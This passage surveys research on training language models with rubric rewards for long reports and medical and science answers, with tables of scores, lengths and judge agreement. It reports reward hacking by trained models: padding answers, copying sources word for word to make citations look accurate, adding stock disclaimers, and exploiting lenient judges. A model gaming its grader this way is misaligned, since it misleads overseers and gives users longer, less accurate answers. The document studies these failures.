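A research plan fits in 750 words, but a deep-research report may need several thousand. Deep-research agents are language models that search the web and the scientific literature in several rounds, then write a report with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open agent from Qwen3-8B. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then used GRPO with rubrics that changed during training.

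A fixed rubric is weak for this task because the model that writes it may not know the recent literature, and because nobody can foresee every undesirable behavior the agent will develop. To make up for the model's gaps in knowledge, Shao and colleagues searched the web for each question before training and gave the results to the model writing the rubric. These initial criteria applied throughout training. They instructed the model to include at least five essential elements per question, each combining several precise requirements, which favors broad and detailed answers.

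To deal with new habits, they added criteria as training went on. At each step:

1. The agent writes eight answers to a question, searching as it goes.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, along with the current rubric, and writes new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse. Positive criteria reward a strength or a relevant finding that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria penalize a fault.
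3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted total goes into the reward.
4. The system discards any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by how widely their scores vary and keeps at most five.

Shao and colleagues write that the negative criteria can suppress behavior such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate because the claim and its source are identical. The criteria can also suppress answers written in computer code. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained the model on a single request for a survey paper, and it wrote some answers as Python programs. Negative criteria against irrelevant code emerged during the run, and such answers became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric.

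Padding is harder for this method to catch. The printed instructions for writing new criteria don't cover length or repetition, so GPT-4.1 would have to notice the problem unprompted. Under the rule in step 4, a criterion against padding may survive if only some of the eight answers are padded, but the system discards it if all eight are equally padded, because they all fail it. The method is therefore better at stopping a fault while it is still uncommon than at removing one that appears in every answer. Shan and Shao describe related risks in letting rubrics and model evolve together, including feedback loops and drifting criteria, though the permanent initial criteria in DR Tulu should limit drift.

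In an ablation, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened with longer training.

### Length and citations in DR Tulu

Output length in this run fell at first, then rose slowly, and began to fall again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model first unlearned unsuccessful habits from the imitation stage and later tightened its answers to stay within the limits on tool calls and output (16,384 tokens). The plotted length includes the text that search tools returned, so a fall could mean shorter answers or fewer searches. The team also ran out of search credits several times, which caused other dips.

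Lengths of final answers are available only for the finished agent and its competitors. The table below lists them with two scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature. The rubric score measures coverage, and answer precision measures relevance. The paper doesn't state the unit of length, but it is probably words.

| System | Answer length | Rubric score | Answer precision |
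|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker-32B | 92 | 36.7 | 94.9 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 1,250 | 78.6 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 1,311 | 83.1 | 98.3 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 1,889 | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 2,091 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2,139 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 with search | 2,359 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,445 | 91.5 | 95.6 |

Coverage rises with length up to about 1,900 and then levels off. OpenAI's reports were more than three times as long as DR Tulu's and covered slightly less of the rubric. The highest coverage on this benchmark therefore didn't come from the longest reports. The table can't show what would happen if one system wrote more, because the systems differ in much more than length.

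The table has no row for DR Tulu before reinforcement learning, so the effect of rubric training on answer length is unknown. During this training, coverage rose from 81.4 to 92.4 and answer precision rose from 91.0 to 98.8. Precision should have fallen if the model had gained coverage by adding irrelevant material. On DeepResearch Bench, another report-writing benchmark, the score for depth rose by 9.2 points and the score for comprehensiveness by 7.9, but readability rose by only 2.9.

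Citations improved even more, with precision rising from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. Roughly, precision measures whether the cited sources bear on the claims, and recall measures whether the claims that need support have it. These metrics are useful and similar to a claim audit, but they test agreement with a source, so a claim that accurately repeats a wrong source still passes.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded citations directly for part of the run, using a formula that can reward padding. It scores each claim from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, and a claim that neither needs nor has a citation gets a 1. If an answer contains ten claims with an average score of 0.5, adding ten generic statements that need no source would raise the average to 0.75. The rise in answer precision suggests that the model did little or no padding of this kind.

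Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for the first 650 steps, then switched it off because it was slow and seemed to have stopped helping. In a test over the next 650 steps, a run without it did about as well as a run with it (61.2 and 60.6 on average across four benchmarks). Citation quality dropped much later, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000, so the final citation scores can't be credited to the evolving rubrics alone.

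As in the co-scientist study, a higher training reward did not always mean a better model. A version that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher training reward than the main model but did much worse on the benchmarks. When the starting model, Qwen3-8B, replaced the GPT models as both rubric writer and judge, the average benchmark score still rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models.

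Language models did all of this scoring. Medical experts helped build an additional test on disease-causing gene variants, but GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The paper includes no expert comparison like the one by Goel and colleagues, so it can't show whether people would prefer the reports written after rubric training, with or without matching for length.

### Benchmarks that count coverage

Most of the evidence on rubric-trained research writing comes from benchmarks that, like HealthBench, also use rubrics to score answers. ResearchQA contains 21,400 questions from 75 fields, with criteria drawn from survey papers. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each question has about 7.5 criteria, and an answer's score is the proportion it meets. The score therefore measures only coverage. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another training paper, evaluates its agents on both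 ResearchQA and ScholarQA-CS2, which includes an answer-precision score that can reveal irrelevant text. A gain on both benchmarks is better evidence of substance than a gain on ResearchQA alone.

Longer reports won't necessarily fix what current agents get wrong. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, has more than 2,500 criteria that experts wrote in 2,800 hours of work. Leading agents, including those from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of them on average, mostly because they missed context that the question only implied and reasoned poorly about the material they had found. An agent could add a section on the implied context if it recognized the need, but summarizing more sources wouldn't repair faulty reasoning.

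Human preferences can also shape the rubric itself, before the agent is trained. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each question. Agents trained on the model's rubrics did better on every dimension of DeepResearch Bench than agents trained on general human-written rubrics or on rubrics from GPT-5. Learning from preferences may bring the criteria closer to what readers care about, but because readers tend to favor long answers, the model may also learn to write rubrics that require more sections.

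### Setting a target length for each request

The 750-word limit suited research plans because they all had the same purpose, but writing requests in general vary too much for one limit. In *ACE-RL*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave each request its own target length. They collected 32,000 requests for long texts from real chatbot conversations and had Qwen3-235B-A22B write a checklist of the stated and implied requirements for each. The model also estimated a suitable word count from each request. The checklists averaged 5.5 items, and the targets averaged 2,269 words.

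The length reward depends on how far the answer's length $L$ is from the target $L_t$, as a fraction of the target:

$$\delta = \frac{|L - L_t|}{L_t}, \qquad R_L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta \le \Delta \\ e^{-\alpha(\delta - \Delta)} & \text{if } \delta > \Delta \end{cases}$$

Any length within the tolerance $\Delta$ earns the full length reward $R_L$. Beyond that tolerance, $R_L$ shrinks at a rate set by $\alpha$. The total reward is the average of $R_L$ and the checklist score, so length counts as much as all the checklist items together.

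This changes whether an extra paragraph raises the total reward. With 5.5 items, meeting one more adds about 0.09. If the paragraph takes the answer far enough past the tolerance to lower $R_L$ from 1 to 0.82, that subtracts the same 0.09, and any further length reduces the total. Within the tolerance, extra text carries no penalty, as under an ordinary rubric reward.

Chen and colleagues report that their method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on WritingBench, a test of writing in many genres, from 57.0 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning with a judge that gave general quality scores reached 70.3. The difference between the two trained models reflects the whole method, so it can't be credited to the length term alone.

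Chen and colleagues designed the length reward to penalize both short and long answers because they wanted to correct models that write too little as well as models that repeat themselves endlessly. The result depends heavily on the estimated target length. If the estimate is 2,000 words for a request that 800 words could satisfy, a complete 800-word answer loses reward, and the model learns to pad its answers.

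## Medical and science training at Scale AI

The first medical reports on rubric training gave HealthBench scores but no answer lengths. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, published both scores and lengths. Three of the team had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team also had the same judge models compare whole answers from the trained and untrained models twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges usually preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't.

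### Four runs and an outside panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. All four runs sampled 16 answers per prompt and limited each answer to 2,000 tokens.

The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions. Language models wrote its criteria in three steps. Several models drafted criteria using a sample answer, and a further prompt merged the drafts. A model then analyzed two of the highest-scoring answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. This last step probably favors detail, because it turns the extra points in the strongest answers into new criteria. Medical prompts have more than 30 criteria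 on average.

For evaluation, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The panel supplied no rewards, so the model in training could not learn the panel's weaknesses.

Mahmoud and colleagues also chose the training judges by comparing them with the panel. On 1,000 prompts from each field, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its mistakes were mostly lenient. In science, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of its verdicts and rejected one that the panel credited in 4.4%. The researchers therefore call GPT-4o-mini the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one.

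They then compared all these models with human experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as pass or fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 82. The strong judge scored about 80 in both fields, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so if training against it still goes wrong, the rubric is more likely to be the cause than the judge. But the experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, which may have been easier to grade than answers from a model trained to score well with a judge.

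### What a lenient judge rewards

With the weak judge, the training score rose until the end of the run, but the panel's score peaked around the middle and then fell. HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. In medicine, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

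To find out how the weak judge went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria it began to credit at each stage of training and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. In the medical run, this share was about 39% at the first checkpoint and rose by about 25 percentage points, so by the end the answers did not meet most of the newly credited criteria. The share rose similarly for versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

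Three kinds of mistake recurred:

- The judge accepted one half of a two-part criterion, or two examples where the criterion required three.
- It credited a claim that the answer only implied.
- It accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made these mistakes despite instructions to fail any criterion that an answer met only in part. All three mistakes reward breadth over precision, so answers would probably lengthen faster under a lenient judge.

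The paper also proposes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. If training works, the gap should close as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Across the four runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97, so it can show when training against a lenient judge has stopped helping. It can't reveal padding that the rubric doesn't penalize, because it compares the model only with its own rubric-prompted answers.

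In this check, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the medical rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Some of the difference may come from echoing the criteria, but the model could apparently already produce most of the required material and, without the rubric, couldn't determine which points were in it. A model in that position can raise its score by mentioning more points that might be in the rubric, which may help explain the growth in length.

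### How much longer the answers became

Answers got longer in all four runs, and in both fields they lengthened more under the weak judge. The last column of the table below gives the change in overall quality, which GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Length after training | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
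| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 75.8% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Length doesn't fully account for the loss of quality. The science answers under the weak judge grew less than the medical answers under the strong judge (2.4 times against 2.8), but their quality fell much further. GPT-4o-mini graded most leniently in science, so the model may have learned to add vague or wrong statements there as well as unnecessary ones.

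The paper gives lengths in characters only for medicine. On 500 RubricHub prompts, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 words to almost 1,000. This 2.8-fold increase matches the run with the strong judge. If the answers under the weak judge started at the same length, they reached about 8,600 characters. The 2,000-token limit allows roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so those answers might have grown longer without it.

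On HealthBench, whose prompts and rubrics the model had not seen in training, the average answer rose from 2,067 to 3,444 characters while the score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. These figures also fit the run with the strong judge, since the other medical model had dropped below 0.28 by the end. The two increases went together for most of the run:

| Checkpoint | HealthBench score | Average length (characters) |
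|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.212 | 2,067 |
| 125 | 0.275 | 2,859 |
| 225 | 0.293 | 3,126 |
| 375 | 0.314 | 3,400 |
| Final | 0.308 | 3,444 |

Up to checkpoint 375, the HealthBench score rose by about 0.007 or 0.008 for each additional 100 characters, with little decline in the gain per character. After that, the score fell slightly while the answers still grew a little. On these figures alone, the extra text looks worthwhile for most of the run. But the score measures coverage and doesn't show whether readers would want the longer answers.

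### The same judges with and without the rubric

To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model on the 500 RubricHub prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. In the rubric-free comparison, each panel member read both answers, rated them on five qualities and gave each an overall score. The judges saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first.

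Judging with and without the rubric both produced a clear winner on 432 of the prompts. The trained model won 373 of these with the rubric, but without it, the same model won only 69 of those 373 and lost the other 304, or 70% of the 432. It lost with the rubric but won without it on 8 prompts. On these prompts, the answer with the higher rubric score was therefore usually the one that the same judges liked less overall.

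The ratings for each quality help explain the reversal. Each rating is the average of the three judges' scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
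| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The gain in completeness is good evidence that the longer answers contained useful material, because these judges weren't checking them against a list. But the judges didn't think this material made up for the answers' other weaknesses.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench than on RubricHub. On the 718 HealthBench conversations where both methods gave a clear winner, the trained model won 68% with the rubric and 43% without it. The rubric-free judges also preferred the trained model in 250 of its 487 rubric wins, or about half, compared with fewer than a fifth on RubricHub. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. That balance could affect the rubric scores, but it can't explain why the rubric-free ratings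 fell less, because those judges never saw the HealthBench rubrics and the model didn't train on them. A simpler explanation is that answers on HealthBench grew only 1.7 times, so their conciseness ratings fell less.

In science, the judges also favored the untrained model, but less strongly. The model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

### What the rubrics paid for

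If the strong judge applied the rubrics about as well as the panel did, the problem may be the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts by what a judge has to check. The table shows each kind's share of the rubric weight, and how often answers met criteria of that kind before and after training with the strong judge.

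| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Suitable style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
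| Freedom from false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five kinds are presence-based and carry 90.2% of the weight, while the last two are absence-based and carry 8.6%. The remainder fits neither type. During training, the rate at which answers met presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the rate for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Coverage of safety-disclaimer criteria rose most, by 34.9 points. A typical criterion of this kind requires the answer to advise seeing a healthcare provider before doing anything, which a model can do with a stock sentence that fits nearly any medical question. These criteria carry about a twelfth of the total weight, so they contributed about 2.9 points of the 13.5-point rise in total coverage, or more than a fifth. Even with the added warnings, the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before.

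Specific statements contributed more, about 6.2 points. One example in the paper is that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A criterion like that is hard to meet with stock phrases, so much of the coverage gain was probably real medical content. This is consistent with the higher ratings for completeness.

The untrained model's answers met about 13 percentage points of presence-based criteria per 1,000 characters, while the text added during training contributed about 4 points per 1,000. Some decline is normal because any answer covers the obvious points first, but with a drop this large, much of the added text may have met no further criteria.

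Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the imbalance between the two types of criteria is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or go off topic. In RubricHub, the imbalance was also partly a design choice. Li and colleagues tried adding criteria with negative weights, and the resulting model scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a model trained only on positive weights. They attributed the lower score to judges' poor accuracy on negative criteria and left those criteria out. Some positively weighted absence-based criteria remained, but dropping the negative weights removed an obvious way to penalize padding.

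Li and colleagues saw no comparable harm in their training runs. They report that accuracy, completeness and communication scores on HealthBench all rose together, and they describe the improvement as balanced. But all three are rubric scores, so padding could go undetected.

### Following each prompt through training

To find out whether the added text was true, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to extract and check the factual claims in answers to 200 of the medical prompts, taken from eight points in training. They then examined whether answers that met more criteria also contained more errors.

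Pooling all the answers gives a misleading result because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that, during training, answers to an easy question go from meeting 50% of the rubric with one false claim to meeting 60% with two, while answers to a hard question go from 20% with four false claims to 30% with five. Coverage and errors rise together for each question, but the correlation across all four answers is −0.8, so better coverage appears to go with fewer errors. This happens because the hard question has lower coverage and more errors at both stages, and the differences between the questions are larger than the changes during training. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

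The remedy is to compare each prompt only with itself. For prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, the researchers subtract the prompt's own average over all checkpoints:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

They do the same for every quantity and correlate the results. In the example, this turns the correlation from −0.8 into +1. With the actual medical answers, they found:

| Criteria met | Length | Total claims | False claims | Error rate |
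|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | +0.525 | +0.439 | +0.204 | −0.008 |
| Absence-based | −0.005 | +0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |

Across all 500 prompts, answers to a prompt tended to be longer when they met more presence-based criteria. They also tended to contain more claims, some of them false, but the share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with presence-based credit. The added text therefore seems to have been about as accurate as the rest, so a reader of the longer answer gets more correct information and also more errors.

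This changes how to read the 0.85-point fall in factual correctness, because the judges' instructions define that scale mostly by the number of errors. An answer with one or two incorrect claims scores 5, one with three or four scores 3, and one with five or more scores 1. An answer can therefore drop from 5 to 1 just by getting longer, with no change in its error rate, so the fall doesn't show that the model became worse at medicine. The count may still matter more than the rate for a patient, because acting on a single false statement about a drug can do harm even if the rest of the answer is true.

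Length and presence-based credit both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Comparing each prompt with itself, by subtracting its average, removes differences in difficulty but not this shared trend. A stricter test would also subtract each checkpoint's average, to show whether the prompts whose answers grew most also gained the most credit. Without that test, the correlation of 0.525 adds little to the fact that both rose. The correlation between presence-based credit and false claims is only 0.204, so the credit accounts for about 4% (0.204 squared) of the variation in false claims within prompts.

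The pattern was the same but weaker on HealthBench, with correlations of 0.166 for total claims, 0.071 for false claims and −0.013 for the error rate. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) later used the same kind of audit to compare two ways of training on rubrics.

### How far to trust the rubric-free verdict

The case against the longer answers depends mostly on the rubric-free judges, whose instructions tended to favor short answers. The prompt includes a rating for conciseness and warns about long lists with errors. It also counts padding against relevance, describing a middling answer on that scale as having "some drift or padding". Factual correctness is defined by error counts, so it too falls with length. Three of the five ratings thus penalize extra text in some way, and only completeness clearly rewards it, so the falls in conciseness, relevance and correctness are not three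 independent findings.

The judge's instructions are reasonable for someone with a medical question, who has good reason to want a focused answer with few errors. But a student writing revision notes might prefer the longer answer, and a judge told to reward thoroughness might have preferred it too. Nobody has published a comparison of these answers under a different judge prompt. Ryu and colleagues tried a second prompt, but only on models trained with other rewards.

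No human compared the whole answers either. The medical and science experts judged single criteria, so their judgments are evidence that the panel can apply a rubric, but little evidence that its overall preferences match those of doctors or patients. In the co-scientist study, Claude's overall preferences matched the expert majority's only half the time.

The agreement between judges from three companies weighs against these doubts. GPT-5.4 preferred the untrained model on 73.0% of the medical prompts, Gemini 3 Pro on 72.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 68.0%. All three rated the trained model higher for completeness and lower for correctness, conciseness and relevance, so a quirk of one model family is unlikely to explain the result. Language-model judges also tend to favor long answers, so their usual bias would have led them to prefer the trained model. But all three read the same instructions,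 so their agreement doesn't show what they would have preferred under different ones.

Each of the four setups also ran only once. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for chance differences between training runs.

### A second laboratory's results

Ryu and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea and Carnegie Mellon University, have since run a near-replication, and the reversal in medicine was evidently not an accident of one run. They used the same starting model, rubric collection and rubric-free prompt, but a different training judge and GPT-5.4 as the only evaluator. Their medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. Their science answers grew from 2,673 to 4,453 characters and won 38.6%, close to the 37.6% at Scale AI. Medical answers met presence-based criteria 15.0 points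 more often and absence-based criteria 3.2 points less often, changes similar to those at Scale AI.

The amount of growth is harder to explain. Ryu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. Its verdicts on whether answers met rubric criteria correlated with those of three frontier models at 0.72, compared with 0.61 for GPT-OSS-120B. Yet the medical answers grew 3.8 times, nearly as much as under the weak judge at Scale AI. A more accurate judge may slow the growth, as it did in both fields at Scale AI, but other training settings must also matter.

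One of their printed answers is an example of padding at this length. A user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers the question, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a list of emergency symptoms, signs off again, and starts over with a section of "Detailed Information". By the end it has recommended the same three antihistamines four times. In a printed science answer, the extra text introduces an error. The model completes a solution that correctly calculates the work done by a force as $2\pi$, then adds a verification step that wrongly treats the force as conservative, which would make the work zero. It still keeps $2\pi$ as its answer.

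Mahmoud and colleagues call their findings correlational. They say heavy weight on presence-based criteria is a plausible reason for the longer answers, and they suggest changing the weights to test this directly. Shan and Shao, however, present that weighting as the mechanism in their survey.

Ryu and colleagues ran the suggested test, and the results give little support to the simple version of the explanation. Raising the weights of the absence-based criteria left medical answers at 9,106 characters, with a win rate of 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, reduced the length only to 8,457 characters, with a win rate of 4.3%. These criteria resemble the universal requirement of Viswanathan and colleagues. Two more criteria among about thirty carry little weight, and an absence-based criterion that names one fault doesn't penalize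 other kinds of padding, even at a higher weight.

A larger change to the reward worked much better. Ryu and colleagues measured precision, the share of each answer's units that were both necessary and correct. They combined it with coverage so that a high score on one couldn't make up for a very low score on the other. When coverage had slightly more weight, the model matched the coverage of ordinary rubric training (35.8% against 35.7%) with answers less than half as long. So more than half of the text in the ordinary answers wasn't needed to satisfy the rubric. Unlike the win rates, this comparison doesn't depend on how much a judge dislikes long answers.

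These experiments support the view that the reward didn't penalize unneeded text, but they don't settle why the model stopped focusing on what mattered. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal in medicine across three training seeds. It attributes much of the problem to adding up scores for separate criteria, and tests this explanation by regrouping the criteria without changing their wording.

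## Two training methods with similar rubric scores and different lengths

Ryu and colleagues halved the length of medical answers without reducing coverage by changing the reward. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, published in June 2026, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI removed the reward altogether. They compared GRPO with a method that uses the same rubrics but has no training judge. On Qwen2.5 models, the two methods earned similar rubric scores, but the GRPO answers were much longer. This is the reverse of a length-matched comparison, since the scores are about equal and the lengths differ. The extra text therefore can't have added much coverage.

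### How self-distillation uses a rubric

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has extra information. Here the extra information is the rubric:

1. The researchers make two copies of the starting model. They freeze the teacher, so that its weights never change, and train the student.
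2. The student sees only the question and writes one answer.
3. The teacher receives the question, the full rubric and the student's answer. It writes no answer of its own. At each position in the student's answer, it calculates how probable each possible next token is.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position.

Suppose the student's reply about the swallowed battery begins "You should", and its most probable next word is "watch". The teacher, which is given a criterion about emergency care, may assign more probability to "take", as in "take your child to the emergency department". Training then makes "take" more probable for the student, even though the student is never given the criterion.

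The quantity that training reduces is the average difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$, and $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. (The paper uses a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, capped so that a few tokens can't dominate.)

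Answers can still grow longer under this formula, even though it has no running total that another paragraph could raise and no lenient judge to exploit. A teacher with unmet criteria in view may favor continuing where the student would stop, and its instructions call for a "thorough response". One printed medical rubric has 23 criteria for a question about which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes. A single sentence naming beriberi and mentioning that vitamin B1 is also called thiamine would meet the two most heavily weighted criteria. Others require at least four symptoms for each of two forms of the disease, in bullet points, and a warning to seek immediate medical attention. Both training methods used rubrics like this one, so the difference in length must come from how each method uses the rubric.

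*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that models write more concisely and express less uncertainty when they have richer information about the correct answer. This may also help explain the shorter answers. But a rubric with 23 demands is a different kind of information, and it could just as easily make the teacher favor longer answers.

### Scores and lengths on the Qwen2.5 models

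Rezaei and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts from RubricHub, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of updates for both methods. GRPO sampled 16 answers per prompt and scored them with GPT-4o-mini, the lenient judge from the earlier Scale AI experiments. The scoring took about 1.0 million judge calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science. Self-distillation sampled one answer each time it used a prompt and made no judge calls.

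GPT-5.4 then scored the answers against rubrics, using 300 prompts from each test. For each run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best RubricHub score:

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | RubricHub, medicine | 19.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HealthBench | 19.3 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RubricHub, science | 24.7 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
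| Qwen2.5-3B | ResearchQA | 54.9 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RubricHub, medicine | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RubricHub, science | 32.4 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ResearchQA | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 |

GRPO scores higher in seven of the eight rows, but its average lead is only about 0.6 points. Most of the runs used a single seed. When the team repeated self-distillation with three seeds for the 7B medical model, the best RubricHub scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. The 2.8-point gap on HealthBench is less likely to be, although HealthBench scores varied more between seeds.

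At these checkpoints, the GRPO answers were about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the self-distilled ones. By the end of training they were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long, and the extra length did not raise the score. Between its best checkpoint and its last, the 7B GRPO model's score fell 1.3 points in medicine and 2.7 in science.

Self-distillation probably lengthened answers too. The 7B model's medical answers averaged about 700 tokens at the end of training. In the earlier Scale AI study, the same starting model averaged 2,086 characters, or roughly 450 tokens, on RubricHub's medical prompts. If its answers to these prompts started at a similar length, they grew by about half.

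When the teacher saw a sample answer written with the rubric in view, instead of the rubric itself, the 7B student's answers were longer and its best medical score was lower (34.0 against 36.8). Rezaei and colleagues suggest the score fell because a single answer may not cover every criterion. The answers may have been longer simply because the instructions for this version told the teacher to "be comprehensive".

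### Training against a more accurate judge

At Scale AI, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge had produced the longest answers, so comparing self-distillation only with GRPO under that judge would exaggerate the difference in length. The team therefore also trained the 7B model with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge from the earlier study.

In medicine, the best scores were almost identical, at 36.7 for GRPO and 36.8 for self-distillation, but the final GRPO answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, compared with 700 for self-distillation. The longer answers showed no visible gain in coverage, even with a better judge.

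In science, GRPO won on score, 39.2 to 35.9, with answers of about 1,200 tokens against 900. Some of the extra 300 tokens may well have met criteria that the shorter answers missed. But length alone doesn't explain the higher score. Under GPT-4o-mini, GRPO's final science answers were at least 1.6 times as long as the self-distilled ones, which implies more than 1,400 tokens, and its best score was only 36.3. The more accurate judge therefore produced higher scores with shorter answers. (The scores come from each run's best checkpoint and the lengths from its last, so they don't describe exactly the same answers.)

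### The claim audit

Equal coverage doesn't establish that the longer answers were worse, since the extra text might have been accurate and useful without matching any criterion. To check its accuracy, Rezaei and colleagues audited the 7B medical models on 300 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.4 extracted every distinct checkable claim, leaving out generic advice such as "see a doctor". In a second call it marked each claim as correct, incorrect or fabricated, without searching the web. The table gives averages per answer, with incorrect and fabricated claims counted together as false:

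| Model | Claims | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| Self-distillation, last audit | 25.8 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 35.1% |
| GRPO, last audit | 38.4 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 45.1% |

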